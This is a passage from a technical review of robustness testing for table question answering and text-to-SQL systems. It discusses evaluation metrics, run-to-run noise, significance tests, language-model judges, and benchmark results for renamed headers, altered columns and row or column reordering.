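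The variation percentage has the opposite problem, because a system with few correct answers has few that can become wrong. The percentage can never exceed the sum of the system's accuracies before and after the table is changed. When Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues edited values in TAT-QA tables without changing the answers, TAPEX had a variation percentage of only 2.2%, compared with 14.7% for GPT-3.5. But TAPEX had answered about 10% of the questions correctly before the edit, and GPT-3.5 had answered 46% correctly.

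RAD can also favour a weak system. In 2026 tests on TrustDABench's spreadsheet tasks, Qwen3-30B-A3B had an attack success rate of 34.9%, about twice GPT-5.5's 17.0%, but its RAD was lower, at 8.1 points against 9.2. If every question had the same number of perturbed tables, dividing RAD by attack success rate would give the share of all questions that had a perturbed table and that the model answered correctly. This share is 23% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 54% for GPT-5.5. These are rough estimates because the number of perturbed tables varies between questions, but they suggest that Qwen3-30B-A3B had a lower RAD mainly because it had fewer correct answers to lose.

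A ratio of accuracies only partly corrects for a system's starting accuracy. In *TableSeek*, a basic retrieval method has a format robustness score of 86.6% and a much better one has 87.6%, but their average results on a scale from 0 to 1 are 0.123 and 0.347. The two methods would look nearly equal to anyone who compared them by the ratio alone.

These scores also don't show why an answer stayed the same. A system that ignored the table and answered from memory would have a robustness accuracy of 100%.

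### Answers that change on an unchanged table

A language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so it may answer the same question differently on two runs. The temperature setting controls how often it picks less probable words. At any temperature above zero, some of the differences between its answers on the original and perturbed tables would have occurred even if the table had not changed.

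It is easy to work out how much. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly from the original table. Between two independent runs on that table,

*expected variation = average of 2p(1 − p)*

*expected "attack success" = average of p(1 − p) ÷ average of p*

Suppose a model always answers 40% of the questions correctly, never answers another 40% correctly, and has an even chance on the remaining 20%. Its average accuracy is 50%. If a researcher ran it twice on identical tables, about 10% of its answers would change between right and wrong, and the apparent attack success rate would also be 10%. The expected difference in accuracy, however, would be zero. Random variation therefore inflates the scores that researchers prefer for showing changes in individual answers.

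Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this kind of randomness prediction noise. For right-or-wrong scoring, its variance is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which is half the expected variation between two runs.

RobuT's published figures don't allow anyone to calculate how many answers GPT-3 gained when table rows were shuffled. Zhao and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 on 200 examples of each perturbation at a temperature of 0.7. For row shuffling, they report 42.9% accuracy before, 38.5% after and a robustness accuracy of 90.2%. These figures imply that the model answered 38.7% of questions correctly on both tables (0.902 × 42.9), which is more than the 38.5% it answered correctly on the shuffled table. The discrepancy is slight, but too large to be explained by rounding. A single run on 200 examples also can't give 42.9%, because every accuracy would be a multiple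 of 0.5%. The 42.9% equals the model's accuracy on the development set, so the "before" and "after" results may come from different questions or different runs.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *MARO* (2026) cites earlier findings that outputs vary even under settings meant to be deterministic, and that this can change the ranking of models. It generates every result three times. *Beyond Isolated Dots* (2025), a benchmark in which models build tables from text, ran models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 five times each. Standard deviations were mostly below 3 percentage points, but Kimi-K2.5's was 7.6 points in one subject area because some runs produced badly formatted CSV. Building a table is a different task from answering a question, but many reported robustness losses are also a few points.

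Evaluators can measure a repeat-run baseline by running the model twice on the unchanged table, then compare that variation with the variation after the perturbation. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter baseline, the variation after a harmless edit. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of answers, a statistically indistinguishable share, so the first result alone is not evidence that the model is sensitive to gender in particular.

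The repeat-run baseline measures random variation in a model's answers, and the paraphrase baseline measures its general sensitivity to wording. If renaming a header changes 10% of the answers and a repeat run changes 9%, there is little evidence that renaming has any effect. If renaming still changes 10%, but a repeat run changes 1% and rewording the instructions changes 9%, the model is fragile, but not especially in its handling of headers. Yang, Levy and colleagues also match the size of the edits, so that the paraphrase alters about as many word pieces as the change under study. They then randomly resample the questions 1,000 times and count how often the targeted edit fails to change more answers than the paraphrase.

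A search for the worst arrangement needs an even stronger control. If a model fails at random 2% of the time, a search that tries 100 arrangements has an 87% chance of finding at least one wrong answer, even if order has no effect. Rerunning the failing arrangement several times would show whether the failure persists.

Fine-tuned models such as TAPAS normally give the same answer to the same input, so they hardly need this baseline. Their results do vary between training runs, and Yang, Gupta and colleagues report the median of five. In their SQA tests, TableFormer had a variation percentage of 0.1% to 0.2%. They attribute the remaining loss of accuracy to tables with identical columns, where the model picks one column and the reference answer accepts only the other. It is unclear why the figure derived from RobuT is as high as 3.0%. Possibly some tables exceed the model's input limit, so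 shuffling them changes which rows it receives.

### Confidence intervals and paired tests

Even if a model always gave the same answers, a different sample of questions would produce a different score. Wang calls this data noise, and repeated runs on the same questions can't reveal it. The two kinds add up:

*total variance = data variance + prediction variance*

Robustness tests have an advantage here because the system answers the same questions from both tables, so a question that is hard in both cases adds no noise to the difference. With *V* and *D* as fractions, the standard error of the difference is

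*√((V − D²) / N)*

For TAPAS, *V* is 0.168, *D* is −0.074 and *N* is 7,636, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 points either side of the 7.4-point loss. This interval is too narrow because the examples come from only 2,831 development-set questions, many of which appear with several shuffles. If each question counted only once, the margin would be about 1.5 points. *MARO* follows a 2024 recommendation by Miller to use clustered standard errors, which account for related examples like these.

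With 200 questions and the same rates of change, the margin would be 5.6 points. Treating the two accuracies as results from separate sets of questions would give a margin of 9.7 points.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the questions in RW and WR. If a perturbation had no net effect, each of these questions would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Suppose a system loses nine answers out of 200 and gains none. With no net effect, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.4%. If the system loses 14 and gains five, the net loss is still nine answers, or 4.5 points, but the probability is 6.4%, above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

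Some recent studies of prompts use this test. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) applies it to each model's results on original and reworded questions. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) compares methods of answering multiple-choice questions by counting how many questions each method "broke" and "fixed". It corrects for 36 comparisons on each benchmark, since a few would probably appear significant by chance. An interval is often more informative than the test alone. In *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), one comparison of two models showed no significant difference, but its interval extended 25 points in each direction, so a large difference was still possible.

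McNemar's test can also miss instability entirely. The version of TAPAS with 63.4% accuracy before and after the shuffle would show no significant effect because its gains and losses were equal, and adding more questions with the same balance would not change that. A researcher has to compare the variation percentage with a repeat-run baseline to establish that the shuffle affected individual answers.

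Averaging over several answers to each question makes small effects easier to detect. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect a difference as small as 11 points. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang finds that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, which is why averaging helps so much. The same should apply when comparing one model on two versions of a table, although averaging does not reduce the noise from having too few questions.

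### Exact match and language-model judges

All of these calculations depend on marking the answers correctly. RobuT and FREB-TQA both use exact match, so if the reference is "Ghana", "It was Ghana" may count as wrong. This can distort a robustness score when a perturbation changes the form of an answer. A system that answered "48,000" might answer "48 thousand" after a change of units, and exact match would mark the new answer wrong.

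The alternative to rule-based marking is a language-model judge, a second model that decides whether an answer matches the reference. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid marking. The accuracy of one Gemma model had a standard deviation of 0.28 across prompts with rule-based marking, but 0.005 with a judge. On the science test ARC-Challenge, using a judge raised the average correlation between the rankings of open models under different prompts from 0.30 to 0.92. Well-designed rules gave results about as stable as the judge's, so rule-based marking causes this problem only when the rules are crude.

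The choice between exact match and a judge matters less when answers are short and precise. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found a gap of 81.9 points between the two methods for one model's answers to questions about text. In *ReCoQA* (2026), whose questions about property require exact data, they differed by at most 0.31 percentage points across four models. The *ReCoQA* judge still rejected correct lists because the items were in a different order, and it wrongly accepted a list of items as the answer to a "how many" question. The first mistake is a particular problem when testing row shuffling, because a model that lists items in table order will list them in a different order after the rows are shuffled.

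Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, tested Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters as a judge of table answers. They generated 175 correct and 175 incorrect answers, had people check them, and gave them to the model. It recognised 95.8% of the correct answers and 99.2% of the incorrect ones. Common measures of text similarity did much worse. For a question whose answer was a population of 1,375, one measure gave a score of 0.83 to a correct answer and 0.81 to an answer of 45,000.

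An error rate of 4.2% on correct answers has a small effect on measured accuracy but a larger one on measured robustness. Suppose a system is always right but words its answers differently for the two tables, and the judge's errors on the two wordings are independent. The measured variation percentage would then be about 8%, even though the system is perfectly robust.

Judges are also somewhat unstable. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that replacing rigid marking with a judge leaves open how sensitive the judge is to its prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the better of two responses under two equivalent sets of instructions, and its majority choice was the same under both for only eight of ten questions. For GPT-4.1-mini, it was the same for seven. Ten questions is a tiny sample, and choosing between two responses is harder than checking a number against a reference.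 *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* limits such errors by sending the judge only the answers that fail exact match. A robustness study that did the same would also need to give the judge identical instructions for the original and perturbed tables, or a change in the marking could be mistaken for a change in the system.

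## Annotated benchmarks of renamed headers and altered columns

Before 2023, most robustness tests of table QA systems used a single kind of change, usually one a program could make, such as shuffling the rows. RobuT, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2023, was the first benchmark to test the same systems on many kinds of change, and people made most of the changes.

### The design of RobuT

Zhao and colleagues made ten kinds of change to the development sets of WikiTableQuestions (2,831 questions), WikiSQL (8,421 questions) and SQA (784 question sequences). Two replace headers with synonyms or abbreviations. Five alter the table's contents by shuffling the rows, shuffling the columns, splitting a column, masking a column or adding one. Two reword the question, and the last combines two or three changes from different groups.

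The 15 graduate students worked for about 30 days at $10 to $12 an hour. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 100 tables with renamed headers cost about $60 and 100 tables with a split column about $100.

When the students reworded questions, they could see the answers of TaBERT, a small table model, and had to find a wording that changed them. This selection probably makes the question tests harder for other models than ordinary paraphrases would be. The students didn't have to change a model's answers when they edited tables, so the table tests don't have this bias.

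Each altered example comes with its original. Accuracy on the originals differs between tests because each change can be applied to only some of the tables. For example, TAPEX correctly answered 57.3% of all WikiTableQuestions development questions, but 61.2% of the original questions in the column-splitting test. The counts for the individual tests add up to 126,113 altered examples, although the paper gives a total of 143,477.

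Zhao and colleagues tested four fine-tuned table models (TAPAS, TableFormer, TAPEX and OmniTab), each trained only on the original tables of the dataset being tested. They also tested GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), which had no training for the task beyond two worked examples in its prompt.

### Results on WikiTableQuestions

The table gives the change in accuracy in points, with the robustness accuracy in brackets:

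| Change | TAPAS | TableFormer | TAPEX | OmniTab | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in header | −6.2 (81.1) | −5.9 (83.2) | −5.9 (84.6) | −4.5 (88.0) | −1.8 (90.7) |
| Abbreviations in header | −8.3 (76.1) | −8.2 (76.9) | −6.1 (83.7) | −2.8 (89.5) | −2.3 (93.8) |
| Shuffled rows | −7.4 (74.8) | −0.1 (97.0) | −11.2 (71.7) | −9.4 (77.8) | −4.4 (90.2) |
| Shuffled columns | −3.2 (86.5) | −0.2 (99.1) | −5.9 (81.4) | −2.4 (89.2) | −0.9 (93.3) |
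| Split column | −8.4 (73.4) | −7.5 (74.8) | −13.4 (71.4) | −11.6 (74.7) | −5.7 (81.4) |
| Masked column | −2.7 (91.0) | −3.3 (87.2) | −2.3 (94.6) | −2.4 (94.9) | −0.5 (97.0) |
| Added column | −1.8 (89.3) | −3.2 (83.5) | −7.0 (80.1) | −4.4 (84.8) | −4.5 (85.6) |
| Mix | −12.5 (64.7) | −12.3 (63.4) | −12.5 (70.5) | −11.3 (74.0) | −6.8 (83.2) |

Splitting a column was the most damaging single change for all five systems by robustness accuracy. Four of them also lost more points to splitting than to anything else except the mix of changes, with TAPEX falling from 61.2% to 47.8%. The fifth, TableFormer, lost slightly more to abbreviations.

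Row order mattered more than column order for every system except TableFormer. TAPEX lost 11.2 points when the rows were reordered and 5.9 when the columns were. This is consistent with systems relying on row position, since answers in this dataset often come from the first or last few rows.

TableFormer, which lacks TAPAS's row and column numbers, lost almost no accuracy when rows or columns were shuffled. But it lost about as much as TAPAS on renamed headers, so the design change helped only with reordering. OmniTab, the further-trained version of TAPEX, lost less than half as much as TAPEX on abbreviations and shuffled columns, but nearly as much on shuffled rows and split columns.

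GPT-3 lost the fewest points on five of the eight tests. TableFormer lost fewer on both shuffles, and three of the fine-tuned models lost fewer when annotators added a column, though OmniTab only barely. GPT-3 also had the lowest starting accuracy, 42.9% on the development set, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. Its high robustness accuracy suggests that the low starting accuracy does not fully explain its small losses.

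But Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-3 on only 200 examples of each change. Its accuracies and robustness accuracy for synonyms imply that about 4% of its answers went from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. The 95% margin of error on its 1.8-point loss is therefore about 3.4 points, too wide to distinguish the loss from zero. The later gpt-3.5-turbo had similar robustness accuracies, at 90.9% for synonyms and 82.0% for split columns.

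The mix is hard to interpret because it can include a reworded question. The paper also misprints OmniTab's starting accuracy in the mix as 64.5%. Combined with the robustness accuracy of 74.0%, that figure would mean OmniTab kept 47.7% of all answers right, which is impossible because its final accuracy was 43.2%. A starting accuracy of 54.5% fits both the robustness accuracy and the 11.3-point loss.

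### Renamed headers and the wording of the questions

The question "Which country was the runner-up in 2013?" contains the header "Runner-up", so a system can find the right column by matching the strings, without using the word's meaning. Renaming the header "Second place" removes the match. The cells don't help much, because the Winner column also contains countries. A question about the host would be easier, since only one column contains cities.

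This shortcut should be most common on WikiSQL, whose questions began as queries containing the column names, and the results are consistent with this. On WikiSQL, synonyms lowered TAPAS's score by 19.0 points, TableFormer's by 16.7, TAPEX's by 14.8 and OmniTab's by 11.6, roughly two and a half to three times their losses on WikiTableQuestions. The fine-tuned models answered more questions correctly on WikiSQL before the change, but they also lost a larger share of those correct answers. For example, TAPAS's robustness accuracy was 73.1% on WikiSQL, compared with 81.1% on WikiTableQuestions.

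GPT-3, which was not fine-tuned on WikiSQL, lost only 3.6 points on that dataset. Its robustness accuracy for synonyms was 91.8%, slightly higher than on WikiTableQuestions. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-3 is also far larger than the other models and had much more varied training. Still, the simplest explanation is that the fine-tuned models learned to match headers because matching worked well on their training questions.

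Rewording the question also breaks the match between question and table. When annotators replaced key words in WikiSQL questions, TAPAS lost 23.8 points and GPT-3 lost 4.1. The way the annotators chose the wordings probably inflated the fine-tuned models' losses, but the pattern is the same as for headers. Zhao and colleagues used the contrast between the fine-tuned models and GPT-3 to motivate LETA, in which a large language model generates altered training examples for smaller models.

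Zhang, Luu and Zhao (2024), in *SYNTQA*, extended the WikiSQL tests to a text-to-SQL system, which writes a query from the question and mainly the table's headers. They fine-tuned T5, a general text-to-text model, for this purpose and compared it with OmniTab, which answers directly from the serialized table:

| Change to WikiSQL table | Text-to-SQL | End-to-end | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
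| Synonyms in header | 84.7 → 72.6 | 84.7 → 73.0 | 93.1 → 86.5 |
| Abbreviations in header | 84.4 → 76.2 | 84.2 → 74.3 | 92.9 → 87.5 |
| Added column | 81.0 → 79.7 | 81.5 → 70.3 | 90.7 → 87.5 |
| Split column | 89.6 → 48.7 | 91.6 → 54.8 | 95.5 → 58.5 |

Both systems lost about 12 points when synonyms replaced the headers. Abbreviated headers lowered the score of OmniTab, the end-to-end system, slightly more than that of the text-to-SQL system, even though the text-to-SQL system relies less on the cells. OmniTab evidently did not use the cells in its input when the header changed.

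When a column was added, the text-to-SQL system lost only 1.3 points, but the end-to-end system lost 11.2. The new column may distract the end-to-end system. It also makes the serialized table longer, and Zhang, Luu and Zhao note that end-to-end models must truncate tables that exceed their input limit. Some of the loss could therefore come from cells that no longer fit rather than from how well the model interprets the table.

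The last column of the table shows how often at least one of the two systems was right. With synonyms this share fell by 6.6 points, about half as much as the accuracy of either system, so the two often failed on different questions. Zhang, Luu and Zhao made use of this by training a classifier to pick the more probable of the two answers. It reached 79.6% accuracy on tables with synonyms, 6.6 points above the better single system, but gained only 1.5 points on split columns.

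### Split columns and answers that no longer match

Splitting a column lowered the text-to-SQL system's score by 40.9 points and the end-to-end system's by 36.8. The share of questions that at least one of them answered correctly fell by 37.0 points, from 95.5% to 58.5%, so these two quite different systems failed on largely the same questions.

Either the systems failed to connect the questions with the new columns, or they found the right cells but their answers failed exact match. For example, a system might return 2 and 0 when the reference answer is still "2–0".

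If rejected answers account for much of the loss, very different systems should have similar robustness accuracies, because the same reference answers would be out of reach for all of them. RobuT's figures show this pattern:

| Robustness accuracy (%) | TAPAS | TableFormer | TAPEX | OmniTab | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, WikiSQL | 73.1 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 82.0 | 91.8 |
| Split column, WikiSQL | 56.4 | 58.8 | 57.1 | 57.6 | 56.4 |
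| Split column, SQA | 62.1 | – | 58.9 | – | 60.8 |
| Split column, WikiTableQuestions | 73.4 | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.7 | 81.4 |

The five systems' scores on WikiSQL span almost 19 points when synonyms replace the headers. When columns are split, the scores are within 2.4 points of each other and GPT-3 has no advantage.

A second clue is that splitting is much more harmful on SQA, where answers are always cells, than on WikiTableQuestions, where many answers are counts or differences that a split leaves intact. SQA isn't more fragile in general, since the three systems tested on it kept a slightly larger share of their correct answers there than on WikiTableQuestions when the headers changed to synonyms.

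The effect can be written as

*robustness accuracy = (1 − f) × r*

where *f* is the share of the originally correct answers whose reference no system can be expected to match after the split, and *r* is the share the system keeps among the rest. A robustness accuracy of 57% is consistent with *f* = 0 and *r* = 57%, in which case the system has failed badly. It is equally consistent with *f* = 40% and *r* = 95%, in which case it has hardly failed at all. Zhao and colleagues don't report *f*, and only a check of the individual answers could establish it.

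The clustering and the contrast with SQA suggest that unmatched references cause a large part of the loss on WikiSQL, perhaps most of it. They don't prove this, because TAPEX and GPT-3 generate text and could in principle join 2 and 0 back into "2–0", and questions that require this might be hard for every system. The losses on WikiTableQuestions are probably a better measure of misunderstanding, although unmatched references cause some of them too.

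### Renamed columns in text-to-SQL benchmarks

Text-to-SQL benchmarks avoid outdated reference answers because they include reference queries. If a column changes, researchers rewrite the reference query to use the new column and run it on the new database. They then compare its result with that of the system's query, a measure known as execution accuracy.

These studies are also a more demanding test of header names, because a parser has little else to identify which column a question is about. Its input is usually the question and the schema, which lists the tables, their columns and the links between them, with few or no cell values.

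ADVETA (Pi and colleagues, 2022), an early benchmark of this type, renames columns and adds new ones. *Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reuses ADVETA's synonyms for column names in a wider set of 17 tests based on Spider, a popular benchmark with many different databases. Three of the tests change the database, and the others change the question or the meaning of the query.

Chang and colleagues kept only examples in which the reference query uses a changed column, because Ma and Wang had found that changing columns the query did not need lowered models' scores by only 2.5 points on average. Zhao and colleagues describe no such filter for RobuT, so some of its renamed headers may have been irrelevant to the question, which would make models' losses on RobuT look smaller.

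The strongest system in *Dr.Spider* was Picard, a three-billion-parameter version of T5 that rejects invalid SQL as it generates a query. Renaming headers with synonyms reduced its accuracy from 73.0% to 56.5%, and abbreviating them reduced it from 74.9% to 64.7%. An older parser, RAT-SQL, fell from 65.7% to 45.4% with synonyms and from 67.0% to 44.2% with abbreviations. In one example, Picard correctly answered a question about the "3 youngest winners" until the column "winner_name" was renamed "champ_name".

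Chang and colleagues trace this to how Spider was made. The people who wrote its questions knew SQL and could see the schema, so their wording follows the column names closely. Models trained on such questions can do well by matching words in the question to column names.

The third database test replaces columns with others that contain equivalent information. It splits full names into first and last names, turns a text column for sex into a true-or-false column, or replaces age with year of birth. Picard fell from 88.7% to 43.7% and RAT-SQL from 79.8% to 12.0%. The reference queries matched the new columns, so outdated answers can't explain these losses. Fine-tuned models in 2023 therefore often made real errors on altered columns, whatever share of the losses in RobuT such errors explain. But this test is also harder than one that only splits columns, because a parser may have to calculate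 an age from a year of birth as well as use a new column name.

### Schema changes with newer models

*EvoSchema* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies ten types of change to BIRD, a text-to-SQL dataset with larger and more realistic databases than Spider. It adds, removes, renames, splits and merges both columns and tables. GPT-3.5 generated the new names, and GPT-4 generated the table splits and merges. About 30% of GPT-4's splits and merges were of low quality, so annotators with SQL expertise spent roughly 175 hours checking and correcting them.

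The tests cover GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, through interface versions from 2023, and four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Despite its 2026 date, the study is therefore no guide to the models of 2026. These are the execution accuracies of GPT-4 and of two open models after fine-tuning on the unaltered BIRD data:

| Schema | Examples | GPT-4 | Code Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
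| Original | 1,068 | 47 | 58 | 59 |
| Renamed columns | 947 | 45 | 54 | 55 |
| Renamed tables | 1,063 | 47 | 56 | 55 |
| Split columns | 37 | 46 | 41 | 35 |
| Merged columns | 44 | 68 | 70 | 70 |
| Added tables | 1,014 | 48 | 40 | 39 |
| Split tables | 824 | 47 | 38 | 36 |

Renaming columns lowered scores by only 2 points for GPT-4 and 4 for the two open models, far less than Picard lost in *Dr.Spider*. Some of the difference may be due to better models, but the studies also selected their examples differently. Zhang, Qian and colleagues renamed randomly chosen columns, many of which the query presumably did not need.

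The rows of this table also cover different sets of questions, unlike the paired tests in RobuT and *Dr.Spider*. Merging columns appears to raise GPT-4's accuracy by 21 points, so those 44 questions must be easier than average. The drop for split columns is equally uncertain, because Mistral's 35% is 13 correct answers out of 37, with a margin of about 15 points either side. Still, a fall from 59% is too large to dismiss as chance alone.

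A separate human evaluation, on samples of up to 200 examples, was less favourable to GPT-4. Evaluators judged 62% of its queries correct on the original schemas, 57% with renamed columns and 46% with split columns. Zhang, Qian and colleagues added this evaluation because a wrong query can return the right result by accident, for example when it and the correct query both return nothing. The results cast doubt on the idea that splitting columns did not affect GPT-4, but the sample of split columns is just as small.

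The clearest shortcut in the study was joining every table in the input. Code Llama lost 18 points when the schema contained irrelevant tables, while GPT-4 lost none. The open models had learned to join every table during fine-tuning, when they received only the tables that each query needed. Zhang, Qian and colleagues tested this explanation by adding irrelevant tables to the training examples. A score for choosing the right tables, which had dropped from 89.8 to 57.9 on the altered schemas, recovered to 88.0.

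### One database, ten designs

In *Same Data, Different Schemas*, Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026) tested more recent models on a deeper redesign. They turned one diagram of a database's entities and their relationships into ten schemas and loaded the same data into each.

One of their two databases describes a social media service with streamers, subscribers and video clips. A designer could put every account in one table with a column for its type, or put streamers and subscribers in separate tables. A list, such as the alternative names of a tag, could be in a single cell or in a separate table. These designs store the same facts, but a question that needs a simple filter in one may need several joins in another.

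For each of 15 questions, every model received one schema at a time and wrote a PostgreSQL query. Kanchinadam and colleagues had no reference queries, so they measured how often the queries for two schemas returned the same result. To prevent trivial mismatches, they sorted the rows before comparing results and told the models to return only identifiers where possible.

| Average agreement between schemas (%) | Social media | Retail |
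|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6 | 88.7 |
| Claude | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT | 43.6 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek | 33.9 | 47.4 |

The social media test used models such as Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the retail test used some newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kanchinadam and colleagues attribute the higher agreement on the retail test partly to the newer models and partly to less ambiguous questions.

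Agreement between pairs is a stricter measure than accuracy. Ten schemas form 45 pairs. If a model answers a question correctly with nine schemas and wrongly with one, only 36 pairs agree, or 80%. With three different wrong answers, 21 pairs agree, or 47%. Gemini's 81.6% on social media is therefore about what one differing result per question would produce, and GPT's 43.6% would need slightly more than three. The measure can also be too lenient, because two queries count as agreeing when they make the same mistake, or when they differ but happen to give the same result on this data.

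Results were usually consistent for simple counts over one relationship, but not for questions that combined several. Some mistakes were related to the schema's design. One schema stores live streams and other live material in a table called "live_content", with a column for the type. When asked how many clips came from each live stream, Claude didn't filter by type, which added about 2,000 records. Another schema has no separate table for creators, and a query that used the streamers table instead returned 1,480 rows rather than 2,843.

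In the first case, the name "live_content" shares a word with the question, but the table contains more than live streams. In the second, the query treated streamers, only one kind of creator, as all the creators. Kanchinadam and colleagues suggest that models often rely on surface resemblances between a question's words and a schema's names. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the ten schemas differ in both structure and table names.

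Some disagreement has causes other than the schema. The models received no cell values, so a query might filter for "clip" when the database has "Clip". DeepSeek also gave a correct query for one schema and an incorrect one for another, although the tables needed for that question had the same structure in both. Random variation between runs could explain this, but the study has no baseline from repeated runs to show how common such variation is.

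On the retail data, the researchers also added the original diagram and a description of each schema's design to the prompt, which reduced the overall disagreement to about 10%. Much of the inconsistency therefore came from missing information about what the tables represented, which a person new to the database would also have lacked.

### Literal overlap and current models

The fine-tuned models of 2020 to 2023 clearly depended on literal overlap between question and header. Large language models seem to depend on it much less, judging by the small losses of GPT-3 in RobuT and GPT-4 in *EvoSchema*. These schema studies provide only indirect evidence about the models of 2026, because Kanchinadam and colleagues vary the structure as well as the names, and a third study from that year changes the question.

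*LLM NL2SQL Robustness* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each of 200 Spider questions, the models wrote a single query without running it. On 135 harder questions from Spider 2.0, they worked as agents that could explore the database and correct their queries. The changes to the questions included typos, odd spacing, new tenses, translation into Chinese, and translation into Chinese and back. Each result is an average of five runs.

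Several of these changes had little effect on the models' performance. In the single-query test, random typos and the two kinds of translation did the most harm. In the agent test, unusual capitals and spacing made little difference, but accuracy fell more when the question was in Chinese, had been translated back into English or had altered word endings. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the results can't show whether working as an agent caused this difference, because the two tests use different questions.

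Back-translation can remove words that a question shares with a header, so a drop in score is consistent with models relying on word matching. It can also shift the meaning slightly, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. The same applies to SQL2NL, a 2025 method that generates paraphrases from the reference query. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, such paraphrases lowered the score of a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model by about 10 points, and the scores of smaller models by proportionally more.

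Tu and colleagues also gave the agents one, two or five unrelated databases alongside the right one. Accuracy fell, especially when the extra databases had similar names, such as "Brazilian_E_Commerce" beside "E_commerce". Names evidently still influence where a current model looks for an answer. However, choosing between similar database names is a different task from recognising a familiar column that has been renamed.

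## Controlled tests of position and orientation

Fully shuffling a table's rows changes several things at once. If the 2013 row of the finals table moves from second position to last, it is further from the header and beside different rows, and the years are no longer in order. Any of these changes could cause a wrong answer.

A random shuffle can also hide a strong preference for one end of the table. Let *a(j)* be a system's accuracy when the answer is in row *j* of *n*, and *q(j)* the share of questions whose answer is in row *j* of the original table. Then

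*accuracy before = Σ q(j) × a(j)*

*accuracy after = (1/n) × Σ a(j)*

If every row originally contains the answer equally often, each *q(j)* is 1/*n* and the two accuracies are equal. This holds even for a system that is always right about the top row and always wrong about the bottom one, because it gains as many correct answers when rows move up as it loses when rows move down. Random shuffles like those in *MMTU* (2025), a large benchmark of table tasks, can therefore show that models are sensitive to order without showing which positions they favour. To measure which positions models favour, researchers have to move the relevant row and keep the others in order.

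### Moving the row or column that contains the answer

Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues built such a test into FREB-TQA in 2024. To get questions with a single-cell answer, they took the WikiSQL questions whose query involves no calculation, the first question of each SQA sequence, and the TAT-QA questions annotated as simple table lookups. WikiTableQuestions has no such labels, so they kept a question from it only if the answer matched a cell, the wording had no comparative or superlative, and Llama 2 classified the question as a lookup. In a hand-labelled sample, about 94% of the questions this method picked were real lookups.

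The selection left 6,489 questions from the four development sets, 6,013 of them from WikiSQL. Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues moved each answer's row into one third of its table, or its column into one half, and repeated each test with five random seeds. They left out inputs longer than 512 tokens (word pieces), the limit for TAPAS, so truncation can't explain the failures.

These are the changes in accuracy in points, averaged over the four datasets:

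| System | Row to top | Row to middle | Row to bottom | Column to front | Column to back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX | −0.4 | −2.0 | −2.6 | −3.0 | −3.8 |
| OmniTab | +0.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| TAPAS | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Binder | −2.7 | −3.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 | −3.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | −1.8 | −2.8 | −2.6 | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| Llama 2 | −0.7 | −2.6 | −3.4 | −5.5 | −4.3 |

All six systems did better with the row near the top than near the bottom. Some improved on their original accuracy when the row moved up. Llama 2, for example, gained 1.3 points on WikiTableQuestions and 1.0 on WikiSQL.

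The average gap between placing the row at the top and at the bottom is only 0.8 to 2.7 points, though Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues describe the systems as highly affected by the row's position. On WikiSQL, moving the row made a difference of less than 0.2 points for the three fine-tuned table models. The effect was clearest on SQA, where TAPEX gained 0.5 points with the row at the top and lost 4.7 with it at the bottom. The published accuracies imply that only 138 SQA questions met the length limit, so TAPEX's gap between top and bottom is about seven questions. The five seeds measure variation from the exact placement of the row, but not from the choice of questions.

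When the target row moved in WikiSQL tables, between 11% and 14% of GPT-3.5's answers switched between right and wrong, although its accuracy changed by about one point at most. Shuffling all the rows changed only 10% of its answers. If row position caused most of these switches, a full shuffle should have caused at least as many as moving a single row. Much of the variation was therefore probably random, but there is no repeat-run baseline to confirm this.

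Shuffling all the columns lowered every system's score more than shuffling all the rows did. GPT-3.5, for instance, lost an average of 5.1 points with shuffled columns and 1.1 with shuffled rows. In RobuT, row order mattered more for most systems. The difference in questions probably explains this reversal, since RobuT includes superlatives and comparisons, for which sorted rows offer a shortcut. In a lookup, a system has to match the cells in the right row to their headers, and in most text formats it can do so only by position.

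Moving the target column to the front reduced performance about as much as moving it to the back, so the systems had no clear bias toward one side of the table. They may have learned a conventional column order, such as a name or year in the first column, which either move can disrupt.

### Transposed tables

Transposition did far more damage than any reordering. The last column of this table shows the loss after further fine-tuning on transposed tables, which Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues tried only with the three fine-tuned table models:

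| System | Original accuracy | Transposed accuracy | Change | Change after fine-tuning |
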